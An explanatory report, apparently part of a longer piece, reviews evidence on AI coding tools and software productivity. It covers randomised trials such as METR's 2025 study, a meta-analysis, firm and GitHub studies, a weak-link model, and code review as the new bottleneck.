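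By this formula, 862 bits need about 2.6 times as much work as 829 bits, and 896 bits need between six and seven times as much. The 829-bit record in 2020 took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single core, so the same software on the same processors might have needed about 18,000 core-years for 896 bits.

The jump looks less abrupt against the longer record. The factoring record was 768 bits in December 2009 and rose by about six bits a year until February 2020. On that trend, the 862-bit result came about a year late and the 896-bit one four to five years early, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to count a result as a jump.

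The saving in human effort may have been much greater, but it is hard to measure. Moving this kind of software to GPUs used to require rare expertise, and two people did it with agents in the same month. But they also had many idle GPUs available, which most earlier teams lacked, and nobody has separated the effect of the agents from that of the machines.

Factoring suits agents unusually well. Sound software already existed, the stage that needs the most computation splits into millions of independent pieces, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers. No customer had to retrain staff or convert data. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of GPUs, although the formula implies that each key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit key as equivalent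 to a 74-bit key in simpler forms of encryption.

### Software that does not need more speed

The main objection to the rewriting argument is that most business software would gain little from running faster. When Leiserson asked a class what matters more than performance in building software, the students' first answers were deadlines and cost. Cutting a month-end payroll run from ten minutes to one second would not make it more useful. Interactive programs spend most of their time waiting for a person to type or for data to arrive from a disk or another computer. If a web page takes 500 milliseconds to appear and calculation takes 50 of them, infinitely fast code would save only a tenth of the time.

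Faster versions of old programs also add little to productivity as measured here. An agent that rewrites a company's invoicing system for a GPU produces many lines of code, but the company still has one invoicing system. The rewrite may lower the company's computing bill, but it adds useful software only if the speed lets people do something they could not do before.

Making a program faster sometimes makes it more useful. A weather model that runs ten times faster can cover the same region in finer detail, and a designer who gets a simulation back in a minute instead of overnight can try many more designs, much as managers did with budgets once they had spreadsheets. Such programs are valuable, but they are a small part of what businesses run. Companies that train AI models are the largest exception, because computing is one of their main costs and limits how many experiments they can run.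 For them, even the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved was worth having.

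## AI coding assistants in randomised trials

Researchers have tested AI coding assistants in randomised trials, which compare the same kind of work with and without the tool. This is more rigorous than the evidence for FORTRAN, which IBM judged partly by customers' impressions, or for fourth-generation languages, which Green studied at firms that had already succeeded with them. The trial results conflict. Programmers worked more than twice as fast with AI in one trial and took about a fifth longer with it in another.

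### What a trial measures

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. Without random assignment, a comparison would mostly show that keen programmers adopt new tools first, and they may have been faster anyway. With enough people or tasks, randomisation evens out such differences, and the remaining gap in average time is the effect of the tool.

Reports of these trials often use "x% faster" to mean "in x% less time". If AI cuts the time for a task by a share t, the programmer works 1 / (1 − t) times as fast. A 50% cut in time doubles speed, and a tenfold gain requires a 90% cut.

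Trials time developers on set tasks. They leave out most of the work before a task exists, such as agreeing on what to build, and most of the work after the code is finished. They therefore overstate the gain to a company if other steps limit its output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI raised coding productivity at 718 firms by more than it raised software output. Trials can also understate the benefit, because they miss projects that nobody would have started without AI.

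### Early trials, 2022 to 2024

The most famous result comes from a trial of the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), the experiment involved 95 professional programmers in spring 2022, and the 55.8% is a reduction in time, so the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of people who completed the task.

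The estimate is imprecise. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 21 to 89% less time, or about 1.3 to 9 times the speed. The task also suited the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the server was very basic, the developers could see the tests it had to pass, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Three of the trial's four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

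In three larger experiments, some developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed company among the 100 largest in the United States were given an assistant to use in their normal jobs. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that, across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. The study was published in *Management Science* in 2026 but tested an early kind of assistant that only completed pieces of code. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) notes that the researchers stressed the statistical uncertainty and the differences between the three experiments.

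*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites estimates of 12.9 to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% more at Accenture. Both ranges lie below the combined figure of 26%, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on the company and the estimation method. Splitting changes into smaller pull requests would also raise the count without any more work being done. If the extra tasks were real and hours did not change, the combined figure means that developers became 1.26 times as productive.

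In a trial in summer 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers the same complex task. Those with AI took about 21% less time than those without it, or worked about 1.27 times as fast, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). Engineers who spent more of their day coding seemed to benefit more, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other tools or later dates.

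Faster coding is less useful if other people then struggle to change the code. Borg (2025) tested for this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and others without it. New participants, who did not choose which version they received, then extended the code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how easily they could do this. This is reassuring for a single feature but is little evidence about projects of 100,000 lines, the size at which McKinney saw agents struggle with code that earlier agents had written.

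### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran its trial under harder conditions. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

Becker and colleagues ran the trial in these steps:

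1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
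5. The developer reported the time spent, including any changes that the reviewer requested.

The developers defined their tasks before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so writing more code or smaller pull requests with AI could not inflate the result. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

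The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The plain averages gave +34%. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and after adjusting for this the researchers arrived at +19%. The developers were working at about 0.84 times their normal speed.

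The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the tasks they forecast that it would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they estimated that it had saved them 20%. On a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, needed 119, and later believed they had needed 80. Their forecasts were otherwise fairly good, since tasks they expected to take longer usually did. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

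Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so faster responses from the AI would not have eliminated the slowdown.

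Many readers suspected a flaw in the experiment. The software developer Steve Newman examined the likely ones in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The developers might have worked unusually hard on tasks without AI to outperform it, but that effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it did not. They might have abandoned annoying tasks when they could not use AI, but they left only 13 unfinished, evenly divided between the two groups. Some used AI more than they normally would, but Newman reports that those who used it as usual also saved no time, though they lost less.

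The small sample is the more serious weakness. With 16 developers, the 95% interval runs from 2 to 39% more time, and another 16 might have given a different result. One reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, puts the probability of a real slowdown at 66 to 79%. It also estimates that, if such trials vary as much as trials in medicine and economics, repeats could show anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The trial is therefore weak evidence for any slowdown, let alone one of exactly 19%. It is much stronger evidence that these developers misjudged their speed, because even the favourable end of the 95% interval, 2% more time, is far from the 20% saving they reported.

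### Felt speed

The misjudgement matters because most claims about AI and programming come from people describing their own work. Some developers in METR's trial said that using AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it also took less time.

Such reports have since become more dramatic. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

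Even an accurate report of speed can exaggerate the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked about value because people otherwise tend to report speed, which usually rises more. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold gain in speed. But if the display was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, nobody would have built it without AI, and the gain in value is twofold. METR therefore distinguishes the gain on tasks that people did before AI, the gain on tasks that they do now, and the gain in value. The 2025 trial measured something close to the first, because the developers chose the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

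### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People and work | Tool | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 professionals, one small server | GitHub Copilot | 2.3 times |
| Three companies, early assistants | 4,867 employees, normal work | Code completion | 1.26 times, if hours did not change |
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers, one complex task | AI tools at Google | 1.27 times |
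| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 experts, 246 tasks in their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 0.84 times |

The Copilot experiment and METR's trial differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused their results to diverge. But older tools cannot explain the slowdown in METR's trial, because its developers had much better models than Copilot's users had in 2022.

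Familiarity with the code is the most plausible reason. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. A maintainer who knows which line causes a bug might fix it in 20 minutes, while explaining the problem to an AI and checking its answer might take 30. A newcomer who would need two hours to find that line would save most of that time with AI. The developers also said that the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd piece of code had to stay. Becker and colleagues thought their result was consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

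Experience probably matters for similar reasons, and the gains at the three companies were largest among junior staff. But the experts in METR's trial also knew their code best, so the trial cannot separate the effect of general skill from that of knowing the project.

The code also had to meet different standards. The small server only had to pass its tests, whereas established open-source projects also require documentation, consistent style and new tests. In preliminary work on some of the same projects, METR found that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the central part of a change by itself but failed to meet these other requirements. Short tasks also leave little room to make up the time spent on prompting and checking, and METR's tasks averaged two hours.

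The way people used the tools may also have affected the results. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) observes that the agent in METR's trial had limited abilities and that developers worked with it step by step instead of leaving it to finish a task. Who ran the trial might matter too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes METR's as the first independent randomised trial among those it covers, while people at companies that sell such tools took part in the earlier ones. Their involvement doesn't make the earlier results wrong, but it is a reason to expect tasks and settings that show the tools at their best.

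### The pooled effect

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomised. The studies measured different things, mostly completion time or number of commits, so the meta-analysis converted each study's result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individual results) and corrected for small samples.

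The pooled effect was g = 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it. The percentage of time saved depends on how much completion times vary. For example, if their standard deviation is half the average time, g = 0.33 means about 17% less time, or 1.2 times the speed.

That average hides very large differences between settings.

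| Setting | Effect (g) | Significantly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 0.19 | No |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | No |

Almost all of the variation between studies (I² = 99%) reflects real differences rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published variance puts the effect in a new setting between g = −0.6 and g = 1.3, so the pooled figure is nearly useless for predicting what AI will do for a particular team. Studies with a lower risk of bias had a smaller average effect (0.08) than the others (0.50), although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

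Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as models improved. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. This conclusion seems too strong, because a running average always includes the old studies and so changes slowly, and the most common tool in the collection was Copilot. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) similarly notes that the wider research had mostly tested tools that complete code or answer questions, and had not distinguished agents from them.

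### Why METR's follow-up went wrong

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, to see whether the slowdown had disappeared. It recruited 57 developers, 10 from the first study and 47 new, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The design was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced in February that the data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, which removed the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

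A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers leave out a few jobs that it shortens greatly. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. All the work takes 40 hours without AI and 20 with it, so the developer is twice as fast. If the developer submits only the ten small tasks, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

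The raw estimates that METR (2026) published with this warning were:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers who returned for the second study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that these figures were likely a lower bound on the speedup because of how people and tasks were selected. The trial had other problems whose effects are harder to guess. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long each task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation with AI than without it. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

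The new recruits' result does not quite fit the familiarity explanation. Their projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more, yet their measured gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The difference may mean nothing, because the intervals are so wide and the data so selective. Some people refused paid work on their own projects to avoid working without AI, which shows how much they valued it, though the first trial showed that developers can value a tool that slows them down.

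### Comparing one model with another

If few programmers will work without AI, researchers can compare two AI models instead. In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that continues the training of an existing AI model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

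This design solves the worst problems of the second trial, because participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back the tasks where it helps most. But it measures only the difference between one model and the next, not how fast either group would have been without AI. Making a script run faster also gives people and models a clear score to improve, which much software work lacks. And METR's first result in 2025 suggests that a gain on a set task can disappear in a project the developer has maintained for five years.

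Another proposal, from the LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, is to choose a fixed set of about 50 tasks, estimate how long a programmer would need without AI, and then time people doing the tasks with each new model. At an average of one hour per task, this would cost around $10,000 per model. The weak point is the estimate of unaided time, which would be hard to check once programmers were no longer used to working without AI.

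### The trials and the tenfold threshold

No trial comes close to a tenfold gain in productivity. Even the 2.3-fold speedup in the Copilot experiment applied only to coding. If coding is 30% of a project, the whole project would be only 1.2 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Reaching Brooks's threshold, a tenfold rise in ten years, would require a gain about as large as the 26% at the three companies every year.

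The pilot of November 2026 makes such repetition easier to imagine. Four successive gains of 1.8 times would multiply to 10.5. But one gain between two models, on one task, is weak evidence that three more will follow. Each gain would also have to extend to reviewing, deciding what to build and the other work that the trials did not time. Otherwise the rest of the job would limit the overall gain, as it did when FORTRAN made coding several times faster.

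The trials are better evidence about the past than about the next few years, because the tools change faster than researchers can test them. A trial that takes a year to set up, run and publish may describe tools that its participants have already stopped using. METR published its first result in July 2025 and began the second trial a month later. By February 2026, so many developers depended on agents that the same design no longer worked. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in November that public models were quickly improving at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

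## Coding agents inside companies and open-source projects

Randomised trials time single tasks, so they can't show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Three large studies from 2026 used records of developers' work to study this question. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to double their output. Chen and Stratton studied more than 700 firms.

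All three studies found that AI led to more code. The two that also measured finished software found a much smaller increase in it, or no detectable one. None assigned AI at random, so each study's results depend on how well its comparison group shows what would have happened without AI.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues divided AI tools into three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. The first GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work alone on a remote computer and return a pull request.

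The researchers estimated the effect of each generation in four steps:

1. Find the date when each developer first used a tool, from Microsoft's internal records or from traces in public code.
2. Match that person with a developer who submitted a pull request on the corresponding date a year earlier and had been about as active in the preceding weeks.
3. Divide each person's weekly activity by their own average over the 11 weeks before that date.
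4. Compare how much the two had changed 21 to 30 weeks later.

The comparison group comes from a year earlier because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

People also tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. To measure this bias, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, and 109% after they adopted interactive agents, so busyness can explain only a small part of the agents' gain.

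| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

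Commits rose by a cumulative total of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. With interactive agents alone, lines of code rose 741% and releases rose 20%.

The cumulative figures add up effects on different people, since the study did not follow one group through all three generations. The autocomplete estimate comes from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

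The percentages also give a developer who rarely commits code the same weight as one who commits all day. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by 11%. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained the most from interactive agents, 217% compared with 62% for the most active quarter.

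The 30% gain in releases could understate AI's effect on productivity. It leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. It also leaves out everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, including people who could make their first release only because of AI. And it doesn't count how many improvements each release contains, so it would show no gain for a team that kept publishing once a month but put twice as many improvements in each version.

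However, projects and releases grew much less than commits, and the same researchers found that the number of new apps in online stores multiplied without an increase in use. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

A 30% gain spread over the three and a half years from mid-2022 to the end of 2025 is about 8% a year. That is faster than the 2 to 3% a year in older project databases, but far slower than the 26% a year needed to meet Brooks's tenfold threshold.

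### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. If every part of a product is necessary, improving the good parts adds little while the weakest stays the same. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

In their version, software passes through six layers, which are the rows of the table above. At each layer, people combine what the previous one delivered with effort of their own, such as checking code or deciding what belongs together. If the output of the previous layer grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next layer grows by

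G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous layer's output, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, as the percentage by which the mix of inputs changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. A value above 1 means extra code can largely make up for missing review, and a value near 0 means the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

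Demirer and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between code and review, σ, is about 0.25, so if review becomes 10% more expensive relative to code, a team uses only about 2.5% more code per hour of review.

Suppose software needs just two equally weighted steps, writing code and reviewing it, so θ is 0.5. AI speeds up the writing, and people put the same effort into reviewing as before.

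| Amount of code | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.21 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times as much | 1.26 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2 | unlimited |

With the estimated elasticity, even unlimited code raises output by only 26%, and doubling the code gives most of that gain. The middle column matches Amdahl's law because the formula reduces to it when σ is 0.5.

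The researchers found σ by fitting the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. They also obtained a θ of 0.75, which means that each layer depends more on the previous layer's output than on new human effort. Given the 228% rise in lines of code, the model predicts gains of about 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%).

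With these values, unlimited lines of code would also raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already delivered almost all the gain possible from faster code writing alone. Interactive agents did better, with 20% more releases, presumably because they also helped to assemble files, commits and pull requests. A tool helps more the later it enters the chain, so the same 228% gain at the pull-request stage would raise releases by about 30%.

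The fit is impressive, but it depends on two numbers chosen to match five measurements of one tool, and the model assumes that neither number varies between layers. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

The assumption that human effort stays fixed matters even more. In the two-step example, suppose each step takes half of the hours and people move all the time they save on coding into review. Output would then rise to about 2.5 times its original level, instead of 1.26 times. So the 26% gain applies to a team that keeps its old division of labour, and a company could do much better by reorganising.

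### A company told to double its pull requests

He et al. studied a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. The company was trying to reorganise, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Engineers had commercial AI tools without spending limits.

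The researchers obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated the effect of AI from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. They compared the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after first using AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. This removes lasting differences between developers, which were large, since early adopters had already been far more productive than the rest.

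Output hardly changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, reached about 1.5 times its old level after three months and nearly doubled after nine. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of that doubling is due to AI, because the company may have changed in other ways over the same year. After removing changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues put the gain at 46%, their main estimate. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods are too strict for an effect that grows over time, but the range of estimates shows that the size of the gain is uncertain.

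Developers given a target can also meet it without doing more work, for instance by splitting one pull request into two. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features per developer rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. However, the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

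Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts down in large projects that were ten years old on average. However, the repositories created since 2022 also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for their larger gain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests a month, the April figure comes to about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's pay. Checking the code was a larger burden than the spending.

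The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half.

These shares understate the change because the total had tripled, so the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold. The number of reviews with a written comment rose by only about a tenth per reviewer. Reviewers seem to have kept doing about as much careful checking as before, and the company handled the other pull requests with AI reviewers and quick approvals.

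Engineers did not undo AI-written changes more often than other changes, at least in the months the study covers. That is some reassurance about quality, but the measure does not include faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case and its gain as an upper bound for the industry.

### Completed tasks at 700 firms

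He and colleagues had no data from the company's task tracker, so they could not say how much the extra pull requests accomplished. Chen and Stratton could, because they used data from Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, their sample covers more than 700,000 employees and 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, from 2021 to March 2026. The two economists determined when each firm began using AI assistants or agents, then compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

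After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the rate at which firms completed tasks and larger features did not change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks. Harder tasks therefore don't explain why the completion rate stayed about the same.

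There could still be a gain of a few per cent that is too small to be statistically significant, and firms may do useful work that they never record as a task. But a sudden rise in productivity would be hard to miss in a sample this large.

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests they sent back for changes almost doubled. According to Infobae, firms responded by having 14% more of their employees review code.

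Longer waits and more submissions together make the queue much longer. In a stable queue, the average number of items waiting equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait in days. A firm that received ten pull requests a day, with an average wait of seven days, would have had about 70 open at any time. With 23% more arriving and an average wait of 10.48 days, it would have about 129.

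A longer queue doesn't fully explain why completed tasks stayed flat. Once a queue has settled at its new length, as many pull requests leave it as enter. If pull requests rose by 23% and completed tasks did not, firms merged fewer of the additional ones, put more pull requests into each task, or used them for work that no task recorded. The rise in corrections suggests that at least some of the extra code repaired other code.

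An early version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 firms and also found no significant increase in finished features. Jellyfish suggested that engineers might be using the time they saved for testing, that cautious managers might be giving AI the least important work, or that the benefits might not have arrived yet.

Engineers do not seem to have moved to higher-level work either, at least with the older interactive assistants. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, analysed the descriptions of about 17 million tasks from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were mainly coding that needed little knowledge of the company. After firms adopted interactive assistants, that share rose by one percentage point. This roughly matches the weak-link model's assumption that people keep their old division of labour. Chen and Stratton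 warned that agents might have very different effects.

### Why review became the bottleneck

In a code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it enters the shared program. The reviewer looks for mistakes and considers whether the change fits the rest of the system and whether anybody wants it. AI can write 500 lines in minutes, but a reviewer needs about as long as before to understand them, or longer if the author cannot explain why the code is written that way.

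Data from vendors show the same pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and compared 1,255 of them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives these results for teams that used AI heavily:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Completed tasks | +21% |
| Merged pull requests | +98% |
| Average size of a pull request | +154% |
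| Review time | +91% |
| Bugs | +9% |

Unlike Chen and Stratton, Faros found that teams using AI heavily completed more tasks, but the best teams may have been the first to use AI heavily. Even so, these teams needed about 1.6 times as many pull requests for each completed task, and each pull request was about 2.5 times as large.

Testing records suggest that much of this code does not reach the finished product. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes data on 28 million automated runs from CircleCI, a company that tests and builds software for other firms. Activity rose strongly on side branches, where developers try out changes, but was flat or falling on the main version. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests now rarely slows the work down, and that checking and review are the new constraints.

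Open-source projects have an additional problem, because anyone can submit code to them and their maintainers are often volunteers. The programmer Armin Ronacher argued in February 2026 that when one part of a pipeline becomes dramatically faster, people have to restrict what enters it. One of his examples is Pi, which automatically closes pull requests unless they come from people its maintainers trust. This protects the maintainers' time but also rejects some good work.

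Code written by agents is not necessarily worse than code written by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five agents, found that in popular repositories their pull requests showed signs of security problems no more often than human ones and needed no more follow-up work per line. But Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of the other groups', which gave reviewers more to read, and they waited longer for a first review. The results may overstate the quality of the agents' code, because developers probably gave them small, well-defined tasks.

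### Can AI take over the review?

If review is holding back the gains from coding agents, automating it should release them. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests merged per engineer doubled, without a visible rise in reversals.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human code review. Its main evidence is SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real bugs from open-source projects. Early models solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025.

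This evidence is weaker than it seems, because SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. Code review is partly meant to catch what tests miss, including working changes that a project should not accept. An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. If both misread an ambiguous request in the same way, the code will pass review.

In Chen and Stratton's sample, 80% of firms used some form of automated review by March 2026, but agents wrote only 23% of review comments. The rise in waiting times therefore happened while most of the available automation was still unused.

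When one bottleneck in software development is removed, another step limits output. In Demirer and colleagues' model, an unlimited supply of finished pull requests would raise releases by about 32% if people kept putting the same effort into the remaining steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that deciding what to build and delivering it to users are hard to automate even when coding becomes much faster.

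DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* raises the possibility that the losses between writing code and releasing it are temporary, and occur because companies have not yet adapted their processes. This could be true of some losses. A firm can shorten approval chains and release small changes daily instead of quarterly without any advance in AI, but it still has to find out what its customers want.

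### Better models and longer practice

All of these data are old by the field's standards. Demirer and colleagues' developer estimates end in December 2025, Chen and Stratton's data in March 2026, and He and colleagues' data in April 2026. METR reported rapid improvement in public models over the following months, so today's effects are probably larger. The important uncertainty is whether they have grown for finished software or mainly for code.

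Demirer and colleagues found direct evidence that better models matter. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was stable through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during 2022, showed no such rise.

He and colleagues attribute more of the growth to practice. The more AI-written code a developer had accumulated, the more pull requests they submitted. But the study could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because models improved while developers gained practice. When the researchers tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code because they produce more of everything.

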